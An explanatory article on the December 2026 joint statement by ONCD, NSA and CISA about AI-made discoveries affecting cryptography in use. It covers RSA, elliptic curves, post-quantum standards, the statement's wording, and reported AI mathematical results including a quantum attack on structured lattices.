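# The December 2026 ONCD, NSA and CISA joint statement on AI and cryptography

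## What cryptography is at stake, and which agencies look after it?

On 2 December 2026 the US Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint statement about encryption. They said AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The journalists Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quoted the agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day the NSA separately urged the people who own, run and supply the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography (PQC), methods that should resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers.

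Hurst (2026) noted in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that neither announcement named an algorithm. Much of the discussion since has therefore been inference from the changes the agencies and browser makers asked for, and most of it concerns public-key cryptography. *The Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition* (LaMacchia, Campagna and Gropp, 2025) explains that these methods let two parties who have never communicated set up a private channel over the Internet, and that they underlie the digital signatures on documents, software updates and electronic passports.

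### A visit to a secure website

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank's server start with no shared secret, and their messages cross networks that other people run. Before the user sends a password, the two machines need a key that no eavesdropper can work out, and the browser needs evidence that the server it has reached belongs to the bank.

A browser and a server agree on a shared key in a step called key establishment. A common method is Diffie–Hellman on an elliptic curve, which starts from a public point G on an agreed curve. The browser picks a secret number a and sends aG, the sum of a copies of G. The server picks a secret number b and sends bG. Each side multiplies what it received by its own secret, so both get abG. An eavesdropper sees G, aG and bG, but not a or b. Both machines then use abG to derive a key for a fast symmetric cipher such as AES, which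 uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. That cipher encrypts the rest of the visit.

The browser cannot tell from this exchange whom it has reached, so an attacker in the middle could agree on one key with the browser and another with the bank. A digital signature prevents this. The server uses a private key to sign a record of the opening messages, including the two values just exchanged. The browser checks the signature with the matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them.

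The browser still has to know that the public key is the bank's. It relies on a certificate, a small file in which a certificate authority (CA) ties a web address to a public key and signs the pair. Hurst, who founded Google's CA, describes the chain that the browser follows. An intermediate CA signs the site's certificate, a root CA signs the intermediate's, and the root's certificate ships with the browser. Every certificate in the chain has its own key. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that an attacker who breaks a site's key can impersonate that site, while one who breaks an intermediate's key can sign certificates for any site.

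Signatures protect software in much the same way. A developer signs each update, and a computer checks the signature against a public key it already holds before installing it. For firmware, the low-level code that starts a device, the key that checks the first piece of code is often built into the chip, where no update can reach it. Engineers call this the root of trust. Stern (2026), who leads the NSA's work on quantum resistance, advised in conference slides that all new hardware should at least be upgradable to full quantum resistance. That probably requires a quantum-resistant signature at the root of trust.

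A lot of hardware already in use has no such route. Garrett, a security developer, notes that most TPMs (chips that store a device's private keys) more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256, both of which a quantum computer would break. The NSA has also warned buyers that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

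### The problems underneath

The security of RSA, the older of the two big families, depends on factoring being hard. An RSA user picks two secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product, N. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes the attacker's task as finding p or q given N. In RSA-2048, N is 2,048 bits long, or about 617 decimal digits. A computer can multiply the primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way to factor an N of that size on ordinary computers. Anyone who found the primes could compute the private key from them.

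Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the difficulty of reversing the Diffie–Hellman step. A curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + c, where arithmetic wraps around at a large prime, together with a rule for adding two solutions to get a third. Given a secret number k and a fixed point G, a computer can find kG, the sum of k copies of G, in a few hundred additions by repeated doubling. Recovering k from kG is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and its difficulty protects both key establishment and signatures. P-256 and P-384 are standard curves named for their size in bits, and Curve25519, also about 256 bits, is a popular alternative.

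No one has proved that either problem is hard. A proof for factoring would also settle P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science, so it is unlikely to come easily. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026) accordingly write of "presumed hardness" in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*. Cryptographers rely instead on a record of failed attacks. LaMacchia and colleagues write that confidence in an algorithm grows as people try to break it, and that new research can overturn that confidence at any moment.

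Researchers have found new attacks on respected designs before. SIKE was a candidate in the competition that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran to choose post-quantum standards. In 2022, weeks after NIST advanced it to the fourth round, researchers found a fast way to recover its keys on ordinary computers. HAWK, a signature scheme, survived two rounds of a later NIST process before its designers withdrew it in July 2026 because of a new attack. RSA and elliptic curves have withstood far more scrutiny, over decades, which is a good reason to trust them but not a proof that they are secure.

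### Bits of security

Cryptographers measure a method's strength in bits. A method has n bits of security if the best known attack needs about 2ⁿ steps, so each bit lost halves the attacker's work. The figures below come from NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft of the guidance US agencies use to choose key sizes. They cover only attacks by ordinary computers.

| Method | Bits of security | Approximate steps to break |
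|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 112 | 5 × 10³³ |
| RSA-3072 | 128 | 3 × 10³⁸ |
| P-256 | 128 | 3 × 10³⁸ |
| P-384 | 192 | 6 × 10⁵⁷ |

A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need more than 160 million years for the top row.

A key's security in bits can be lower than its length. The best general attack on a well-chosen elliptic curve takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of points on the curve, so a 256-bit curve provides 128 bits of security. Factoring has faster attacks, chiefly the general number field sieve, so RSA needs much longer keys for the same security. Their shorter keys made elliptic curves attractive on the web, where every connection carries signatures and keys.

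The scale also helps in judging how serious a weakness is, because "weakened" can describe attacks of very different severity. An attack that took 16 bits off P-256 would make it about 65,000 times easier to break. That would be a major mathematical result, but the curve would still be about as strong as RSA-2048, which remains out of reach. An attack that took off 70 bits would be a disaster.

A year before the joint statement, NIST cautioned in its draft that advances in factoring and discrete-logarithm attacks, along with the prospect of quantum computers, had called into question the use of a single number, like those in the table, to compare different kinds of algorithm. Each entry in the table is based on the best known attack, so the discovery of a better one would immediately change it.

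### What a quantum computer would change

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would solve both problems efficiently on a large quantum computer. It works by finding the length of a repeating cycle. For example, to factor 15, we can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the cycle has length 4. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 4, and subtracting and adding 1 gives 3 and 5, the factors of 15. The method works for most starting numbers and also for large N, but the cycle is then far too long for an ordinary computer to trace. A quantum computer can run the calculation on a superposition of all the exponents, and interference between the outcomes reveals the length of the cycle.

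Discrete logarithms also have a hidden repetition. If Q = kG, then xG + yQ stays the same when x goes up by k and y goes down by 1, so the pattern of repeats contains the secret k. *Brace for impact* (2025) credits Proos and Zalka with the first detailed version for elliptic curves.

Longer keys offer little protection here. Moving from RSA-2048 to RSA-3072 makes the best ordinary attack about 65,000 times more expensive. For Shor's algorithm, in figures that Żarski and colleagues collected, the same move raises the requirement from 1,399 logical qubits to 2,043. (A logical qubit is a reliable unit of quantum memory that engineers would build out of many unreliable physical ones.)

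Nobody has such a machine. Żarski and colleagues write that current devices have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits, while an attack is estimated to need hundreds of thousands or more. But the estimates keep falling, and for RSA-2048 they have dropped from about 20 million physical qubits to under one million. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions a design that would need fewer than 100,000, but it would take nearly a month to run and require connections between qubits that are harder to build.

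Elliptic curves have fared worse. In October 2025, Gu, Ye and colleagues estimated in *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder* that breaking P-256 would take about 4,300 logical qubits. By March 2026, another team had estimated that a different 256-bit curve could be broken in minutes with at most 1,200 logical qubits. The two papers make different assumptions, so the comparison is rough.

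Symmetric ciphers are much less vulnerable to quantum attack. The best quantum attack on AES-128 needs about 2⁶⁴ sequential steps, and NIST continues to approve the cipher. The replacement effort therefore focuses on public-key methods and relies mainly on two standards from 2024. ML-KEM replaces Diffie–Hellman and RSA for key establishment. One side sends a public key, the other uses it to wrap a random secret, and only the first side can unwrap the result. ML-DSA replaces existing signature methods.

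Both rest on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker has to find an unusually short step between grid points, or the grid point closest to a given spot. No one knows an efficient way to do this for the lattices in the standards, even with a quantum computer. The problems are again only presumed to be hard, and that presumption is newer than the one behind RSA. Partly for this reason, firmware designers can also choose signatures that depend only on hash functions, which turn any file into a short fingerprint.

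Key establishment has moved to post-quantum cryptography much faster than signatures have. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) urges website operators to adopt a hybrid key exchange, which combines ML-KEM with the older Curve25519 method so that an attacker must break both. In June 2026, more than two-thirds of browser traffic to the network company Cloudflare already had post-quantum encryption, according to the company's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026). Post-quantum signatures were barely past the pilot stage. ML-DSA signatures are larger than the old ones, and browsers, servers and CAs must coordinate their upgrades to use them. A typical visit to a secure site may therefore have quantum-resistant encryption while the certificates still depend on RSA or an elliptic curve.

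All this planning assumed that the break would come from a quantum computer. A classical attack runs on ordinary computers, so it would not have to wait for new hardware. If it is cheap enough, anyone who learns the method can rent the computers the same day. A larger curve or a switch to RSA might well be enough against a better classical attack for some years, but neither helps for long against Shor's algorithm. Hurst recalls that Google's CA chose P-256 because the consensus was that a quantum computer would break P-256 and P-384 together. The larger curve therefore added no protection against the threat everyone was planning for, and the smaller one made the web faster.

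### Recorded messages and forged signatures

An attacker can record encrypted traffic, including the opening exchange, and keep it to decrypt later. Anyone who can eventually compute a from aG can rebuild the shared key and read the whole session. This is called harvest now, decrypt later, and DiMolfetta reported that the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. Upgrading the encryption protects future traffic but not traffic already copied. How much this matters depends on how long the contents stay sensitive. Cloudflare stresses data that will still be valuable in three to ten years, and Żarski and colleagues give the example of patient records, which hospitals often have to keep for decades.

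Forgery does different damage from decryption. Breaking a public-key method amounts to stealing the private key of everyone who uses it, so NIST's guidance on stolen keys applies. According to that guidance, a stolen encryption key exposes the information it protected, while a stolen signing key lets the thief sign false information that looks valid. A stolen CA key lets the thief create fraudulent certificates. In the bank example, decryption means somebody eventually reads the customer's messages, whereas forgery means the customer types a password into the attacker's site or a computer installs the attacker's code as a genuine update.

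A forger has to act while people still accept signatures from the broken method, so retiring it in time prevents the attack, and there is no archive of old traffic to worry about. Old signed contracts are a partial exception, though NIST notes that they keep some value if a trusted timestamp or similar evidence shows that they predate the break. But retiring a method can take a long time. Replacing a root CA's key means that everyone who relies on it must install a new one, and a key in a chip may stay there for the life of the device. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) lists this danger alongside the first and calls it "Trust Now, Forge Later".

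Cloudflare reached the usual conclusion in June that post-quantum encryption is urgent, while post-quantum signatures become necessary only once a capable quantum computer exists. That reasoning is sound for quantum attacks. A practical classical attack on a signature method would change these priorities, because anyone who had the attack could start forging signatures immediately.

### Who is responsible for what

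The ONCD is a White House office that coordinates cyber policy. For instance, a June 2026 executive order required each federal agency to name an official to lead its post-quantum migration and give that person's details to the ONCD and the White House budget office. The ONCD does not write cryptographic standards.

The NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, sets the rules for National Security Systems. These are the government systems that handle classified information or are critical to military and intelligence work. The NSA publishes lists, known as CNSA, of the algorithms approved for them. Its authority does not extend to hospitals, banks or ordinary websites, though companies that sell to the military have to follow its rules.

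CISA advises civilian agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power, water and hospitals. In January 2026 it released a list of product types that use post-quantum standards or are moving to them (CISA, 2026). Cloudflare read CISA's advice as telling organizations to buy only products with post-quantum support for some of these types, including cloud services and web browsers. Routers, firewalls and the equipment that CAs use were still in transition.

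NIST, part of the Commerce Department, writes the civilian standards under a federal information security law cited in Barker's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2019). Its work is also used well beyond civilian agencies. LaMacchia and colleagues recount that the NSA's 2015 call to begin the transition led NIST to launch its post-quantum competition, and that the NSA then adopted part of what NIST selected for its own list. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are NIST standards, and P-256 and P-384 appear in its older ones. In August 2023, NIST joined the NSA and CISA in warning that attackers could target sensitive data now and decrypt it with a future quantum computer (NSA, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2023), but it did not sign the joint statement of December 2026.

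## What does the joint statement say?

The news in the joint statement is in two sentences in the fifth paragraph of the text the NSA posted. In the first, the agencies report that American companies have found something that affects cryptography now in use. In the second, they judge how dangerous it is. Much of the confusion that followed came from people shortening these sentences or mixing them with sentences from another document.

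### American leadership and unsolved mathematics

The opening is political. The agencies write that the United States has long led the world in advanced technology, that the Trump administration intends to keep that lead, and that the security of digital infrastructure depends on it. They compare the present change to the Industrial Revolution. This opening contains nothing about encryption, but it sets the tone for what follows. The agencies present the discoveries first as the work of successful American companies and then as a problem.

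The agencies next discuss "frontier" models, the most capable AI systems of the day. They write that these models have solved "some of the most complex and previously unsolved problems" in mathematics, and that this ability has "real implications" for the systems that protect communications. They don't name the problems or explain the connection, but presumably a model that finds mathematics people have missed might also find a fast way to solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

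So far the argument is general. A model that settles a famous question in one field may still make no progress on factoring, which could be as hard as cryptographers suppose. The worry is reasonable, but the joint statement doesn't report that anything has happened until the later sentence about actual disclosures.

### What "Super Intelligence" means here

The joint statement uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, throughout as the administration's name for AI. The term is not a claim that the models are cleverer than people. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which is on the White House page *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the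 instruction covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but does not change existing laws, regulations or contracts.

The order gives SI the definition that federal law already gives AI: a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. An email spam filter would qualify. Wiley therefore reads the order as changing the term but not which technologies federal law covers. A new definition may come, though only Congress can change the statute. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft the new definition, a period that ended four days before the joint statement.

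AI developers, by contrast, usually write "superintelligence" as one word and mean a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order adds to the confusion by describing today's systems as "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". The administration evidently wanted a name that suggests great power, even though a system doesn't need to be powerful to meet the order's definition.

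Replacing "SI" with "AI" throughout the joint statement doesn't change its meaning. Geller (2026) did this when quoting the agencies in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, printing "[AI]" instead. The NSA used the older term, "AI", as recently as June in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), a warning about frontier AI models from the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The joint statement makes a striking claim about what the models can do in its sentence about unsolved mathematics, but the claim would be just as striking if the sentence said "AI".

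### The disclosure

The agencies write that "American SI companies" recently disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". Both nouns are plural, so there was more than one company and more than one discovery. The agencies do not identify the companies or the methods.

The verb "impact" could mean anything from the loss of a few bits of security to a complete break. "Some cryptography currently in use" is slightly more specific because it excludes designs that exist only in research papers. But it could still refer to an old method in a few neglected products or to one that protects most of the web.

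Privacy and security researcher Soghoian warns in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) against confusing these undisclosed findings with the lattice result that Anthropic had published two days earlier. Outside cryptographers could read and assess the lattice result, but the public must rely mainly on the agencies' own assessment of the undisclosed findings.

### "Immediate and widespread"

The agencies give that assessment in a single sentence. In their current view, reached in consultation with the companies, recent SI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

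Taken literally, the sentence denies only that the threat is both immediate and widespread. It could still be true if a few systems were at risk today, or if most systems will be at risk later.

An immediate but narrow threat might come from an attack that costs tens of millions of dollars in computing time for each key. Very few attackers could pay for it, and they would use it on very few keys. Those keys could still matter a great deal, for instance if they belonged to certificate authorities. A later but widespread threat might come from an attack that reduces the security of a popular elliptic curve by a few bits. Nobody could use it to break keys now, but researchers and their models could build on it. Both cases are hypothetical. The agencies do not hint at the first, and they give only general reasons to expect something like the second.

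Most people will read the sentence more simply, as saying that there is no present danger. People often pair adjectives just for emphasis, and an official who wanted to say "do not panic" might well have written the same words. Journalists took it this way within hours. The subheading of Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that officials see "no immediate threat", and the summary published with Chan (2026), *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems as cybersecurity fears mount*, has much the same wording. Removing a condition from a denial makes the claim stronger, so "no immediate threat" rules out the expensive attack on a handful of keys, which the agencies' own sentence leaves open.

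The simpler reading has some independent support. Soghoian reports that Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the government's advisories and called the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. On 6 December, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the two companies had issued their own statement, which said the weaknesses their unreleased models had found posed no "immediate threat to the public". The companies know what they found, and their denial is broader than the agencies' because it leaves out the word "widespread". But the words "to the public" add a new limit, since they might not cover an attack that only a foreign intelligence service could afford and would use only against embassies or weapons makers.

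According to Soghoian, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that the company had received a briefing and that the matter was serious. This does not contradict Joyce, since a problem can be serious and still leave time to fix it.

The simpler reading is probably right for people who bank and shop online, because no public evidence suggests that anyone is using an attack against them. An organization whose secrets a foreign government would spend heavily to obtain has more reason to be careful, because neither the agencies nor the companies have clearly ruled out an expensive attack on a few targets.

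The literal reading leaves open two possibilities, and a wider threat later fits better with the rest of the text. In their next sentence, which begins with "However", the agencies cite the "rapid evolution of SI" and call on government and industry to upgrade digital infrastructure "expeditiously". They would have had little reason to add this if they expected the danger to stay as it is. The word "current" in the assessment therefore matters, because the agencies were judging the attacks and models they knew about on 2 December and expected the models to improve quickly.

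Consulting the companies made the assessment more useful, because the people who found the weaknesses understand them best. But the companies also have a commercial interest in how alarming their models appear. Without seeing the findings, outsiders cannot check how much the agencies relied on the companies' judgment and how much they tested it.

Some coverage instead overstated what the agencies had said. Geller opened by reporting that, according to the government, frontier models were getting closer to cracking the encryption beneath "all of modern life". In their sentences on the disclosure, the agencies had written of "some" cryptography and had not mentioned cracking. The article's headline was about experts urging calm. Its subheading, that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, put the point better.

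### Executive Order 14412 and the promised coordination

The agencies next describe what the government is doing. Executive Order 14412, which President Trump issued in June, set federal deadlines for the move to post-quantum cryptography. The agencies write that the administration has "further accelerated this effort" as SI capabilities have advanced. They include no new date in this paragraph, so it is unclear how much faster the move will be.

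To carry this out, the administration says it is bringing together AI developers, cloud providers, chip designers and manufacturers, and the companies that run critical infrastructure. The agencies do not explain why they chose these groups, but each controls a different part of the problem:

- AI developers know what their models have found and can guess what the next ones will find.
- Cloud providers run the servers behind a great many websites, so one company's upgrade can protect thousands of customers who never touch their own encryption.
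- Chip makers decide which signature methods go into hardware, where a mistake may last as long as the device.
- Power companies and hospitals own equipment that they cannot easily take out of service.

The stated purpose is to prepare for the "inevitable widespread use of SI capabilities, including by cybercriminals and our adversaries". The agencies have just denied that there is an immediate and widespread threat, but they still consider hostile use of the underlying capabilities inevitable. If one company's model can find a weakness, a rival's model may find it too, and keeping the first discovery secret only delays others from exploiting it. On this reasoning, the useful response is to replace the vulnerable methods before others catch up.

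The agencies place the main responsibility on private companies. They write that leading firms in technology, communications, finance, energy and health care "have the responsibility to provide safe, secure, and resilient services". They add that the administration is engaging more with these firms to support them. This matches the limited authority that the NSA and CISA have over private companies.

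### The "significant threat" in the NSA press release

The NSA's press release of the same day is more alarming and omits the joint statement's reassurance. In it, the NSA writes that the discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", present "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, was "fairly surprised" by the NSA's warning and called it "quite rare".

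| | Joint statement | NSA press release |
|---|---|---|
| Who issued it | ONCD, NSA and CISA | NSA alone |
| Main audience | Industry and the public | Owners, operators and vendors of National Security Systems |
| Who made the discoveries | "American SI companies" | "Frontier SI companies" |
| What they affect | "some cryptography currently in use" | "some cryptographic systems currently in use" |
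| Source of the threat | Recent SI advances | The discoveries together with quantum computing |
| Size of the threat | Not "immediate and widespread" | "Significant" |
| What should happen | "Expeditiously upgrade" digital infrastructure | "Immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography |

The two assessments are compatible, partly because they cover different threats. In the joint statement, the agencies assess recent AI advances. In the press release, the NSA assesses the combined danger from those advances and from quantum computers, an older threat that had been driving the migration for years. A threat can also be significant without being immediate. The NSA's wording suggests that the danger is still ahead. It says adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read "once the capabilities become available", and that organizations must act "before outdated systems can be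 exploited".

Most of the remaining difference comes from the audience. Owners of National Security Systems hold secrets that may need protection for decades, and their opponents include foreign intelligence services with the money to store vast amounts of traffic. An attack that becomes practical only in ten years is therefore already a problem for them. A shopper whose card number will expire in three years has much less to lose from a future break. Owners of National Security Systems also buy long-lived equipment that may be difficult to update.

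In the joint statement, the agencies deny that the threat is immediate. In its press release that day, the NSA calls for immediate action, beginning with the title, "NSA Advises Immediate Transition". The two positions are consistent because the transition takes years, so it makes sense to start now even if the danger is distant.

### Which words belong to which document

Several reports conflated the joint statement with the NSA press release. Matishak and Martin began their article with two phrases from the press release, "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", but attributed them to the joint statement. Later in the article, they correctly credited the first phrase to the NSA.

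The slip changes the meaning because, in the merged version, three agencies say that a combined threat from AI and quantum computing is not immediate and widespread. The joint statement says this only about recent AI advances. That assessment does not cover how soon someone might build a quantum computer that can break RSA, or how much that would matter.

The mistake is understandable because the NSA posted both documents on its website on the same day, each labelled "Press Release". Paoletto reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also issued a joint statement on 2 December, supporting the government's push. Headlines about "the joint statement" could refer to either the agencies' statement or the companies'. OpenAI and Anthropic issued another joint statement on 6 December.

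## Which public AI results lie behind the warning?

The agencies credited frontier models in the joint statement with solving hard open problems in mathematics but gave no examples. AI companies had published several that autumn. In October, models refuted a well-known conjecture about how long some logic puzzles must take to solve. In November, they proved another about how much computation a matrix calculation requires, and Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for lattice problems of the kind that protect ML-KEM and ML-DSA. None of these results breaks a cipher in use, but they bear on how much to trust the evidence that those ciphers are safe.

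### Why mathematical ability matters to cryptography

The case for RSA's security is that able people have searched for decades for a fast way to factor large numbers and have not found one. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely they were to find a fast method if one existed.

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that such a method exists, and a 90% chance that people would have found it by now if it did. After decades of failure to find one, the chance that it exists falls to about 2%. If AI models then start solving problems on which the same community was stuck, human search evidently misses more than people thought. Lowering the 90% to 50% raises the chance that the method exists to about 11%. The numbers are invented, but they show how confidence in RSA can fall when nobody has learned anything new about factoring.

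If a strong model spends months on factoring and makes no progress, that is also evidence that factoring is hard, and better evidence than cryptographers had before, provided the company reports the failure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers who review new attacks, asked for such reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It urged AI labs to share what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each.

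Models had also attacked cryptographic algorithms directly before the autumn. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme whose designers withdrew it that month. It also describes a new attack on round-reduced AES. AES scrambles each block of data in ten or more rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. Neither attack affected a production system.

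### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of three-part conditions on yes-or-no variables, such as "A or B or not C". The task is to find values that satisfy every condition. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Researchers had found faster methods than trying them all, but the time they took still grew exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that this growth is unavoidable, meaning that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles.

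On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that its AI had found. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

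This is an uncomfortable precedent for cryptographers. Many experts had relied on the assumption that no such algorithm existed, largely because nobody had found one, and cryptographers believe factoring is hard for much the same reason.

The new algorithm still doesn't help break RSA. To turn factoring an RSA-2048 number into a 3-SAT problem, an attacker would write down a circuit that multiplies two 1,024-bit primes and give each gate a variable. With schoolbook multiplication, that takes more than a million variables. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would be fast enough to refute the hypothesis, but with a million variables it would need about 2^50,000 steps. The number field sieve can factor the same number in about 2^112. The sieve already took less than exponential time, so the refutation did not change what anyone knew about factoring.

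OpenAI's refutation is a result about logic puzzles, but barely a month later it affected cryptography in theory. CIRG mentions recent classical attacks that use the refutation and run in slightly less than exponential time. They target structured lattices, a family of problems behind the post-quantum standards.

### VP ≠ VNP

For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large matrices, both are sums of an enormous number of products. The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts that let a computer find it for a 100-by-100 matrix in well under a million multiplications. Since the late 1970s, theorists had conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Their conjecture, called VP ≠ VNP, is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in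 the size of the matrix.

Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. For these proofs, the models had to rule out every sequence of additions and multiplications, including those nobody has thought of, whereas refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis took one good algorithm.

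A proof that a calculation is hard doesn't help attackers, and this one does little for defenders because no widely deployed cipher depends on permanents and the theorem covers only methods that add and multiply ordinary numbers. A codebreaker's computer can also inspect individual bits or take remainders. Still, the proof suggests that AI models might one day determine whether some ciphers are secure.

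### What makes a lattice structured

The lattice result is much closer to cryptography in use. In ML-KEM, the owner of a key publishes a table of numbers A and a list b = As + e, where s is a secret list of small numbers and e is a list of small random errors. Anyone could recover s by school algebra if there were no errors, but with them the task amounts to finding the lattice point nearest to a given point. Cryptographers call the problem of recovering s from A and b learning with errors, or LWE.

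The table has to be large, and an unstructured one for 512 unknowns has 512 rows and 512 columns, or 262,144 entries. Designers specify it with fewer numbers by building it from blocks in which each row is the row above shifted one place, with the sign changed on the number that wraps around. If a block's top row is (a, b, c, d), the next is (−d, a, b, c), so four numbers determine all sixteen entries. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the standard, uses four such blocks, each 256 wide, in a two-by-two arrangement, so 1,024 numbers determine the whole table.

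The result is a structured lattice. Mathematicians call the arithmetic of these blocks a power-of-two cyclotomic ring. The width of a block, n, is the ring's degree, and the number of blocks along each side, k, is the rank. The problem is called Ring-LWE when there is one block and Module-LWE when there are several.

A pattern that helps the designer may also help an attacker. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking people in 2022 why they didn't accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured problem, and never getting an answer that fully made sense. But the pattern does make keys considerably smaller. FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, has public keys about twelve times as large as those of ML-KEM at the lowest security level. The pattern had also given attackers little help. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography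 results*, a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, that the most practical attacks essentially ignored it.

### How fast is quasi-polynomial?

Anthropic's algorithm does use the pattern, and for a fixed rank it runs in quasi-polynomial time. A polynomial running time, such as n³, has a fixed exponent, while an exponential one, such as 2ⁿ, has n in the exponent. In a quasi-polynomial running time such as n^(log₂ n), the exponent grows only as fast as the logarithm of n.

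| n | Polynomial: n³ | Quasi-polynomial: n^(log₂ n) | Exponential: 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2¹² | 2¹⁶ | 2¹⁶ |
| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2⁴⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

If an attack is exponential, a designer can offset faster computers by making n a little larger. The same increase adds much less security against a quasi-polynomial attack. Raising n from 256 to 1,024 adds 768 bits of security against an exponential attack (last column) but only 36 against a quasi-polynomial one (second-to-last column).

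The notation omits constants, so substituting n = 256, the degree in ML-KEM, does not show that the standard has only 64 bits of security left. If the exponent were 20 times as large, the quasi-polynomial method would take 2 to the power 20(log₂ n)² steps. At n = 256 that is 2^1,280, far more than the exponential method takes, and the quasi-polynomial method would become faster only somewhere between n = 2,048 and n = 4,096.

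The running time also depends on the rank, k. CIRG gives it as n^(poly(k) log n), ignoring some smaller factors, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If that polynomial were k², for example, doubling the rank would quadruple the exponent.

### The four papers of 30 November

Anthropic showed drafts to several CIRG members on 16 November, and rumours spread before publication. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. According to Aaronson, Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess titles until one matched the hash.

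The papers came out on 30 November. An internal research version of Claude had discovered the results, and AI models had written the machine-checked proofs. The figures below come from a Chinese account, *人类最强加密防线被破解？* (每日天使, 2026).

| Subject of the paper | Pages | Main theorems | Bearing on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum algorithms for integral and module lattices | 283 | 81 | Attacks structured lattices |
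| Links from finding short vectors to other lattice problems | 114 | 24 | Supports unstructured lattices |
| Equivalence of LWE and a short-vector problem | 95 | 19 | Supports unstructured lattices |
| Public-key encryption from a short-vector problem | 49 | 8 | Supports unstructured lattices |

The attack paper covers lattices of small rank over power-of-two cyclotomic rings. Its algorithm finds approximately shortest vectors. It also solves some versions of Module-LWE when the secret and errors are short and the numbers in the table meet certain conditions. According to 每日天使, the central idea is to split the lattice into nested layers ordered by how densely their points are packed. The secret and its errors lie in the densest layer, so an attacker who finds that layer has solved the equations. A quantum computer draws random samples from a companion lattice, and an ordinary computer uses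 them to reconstruct the layers one at a time. A fast check then confirms the answer.

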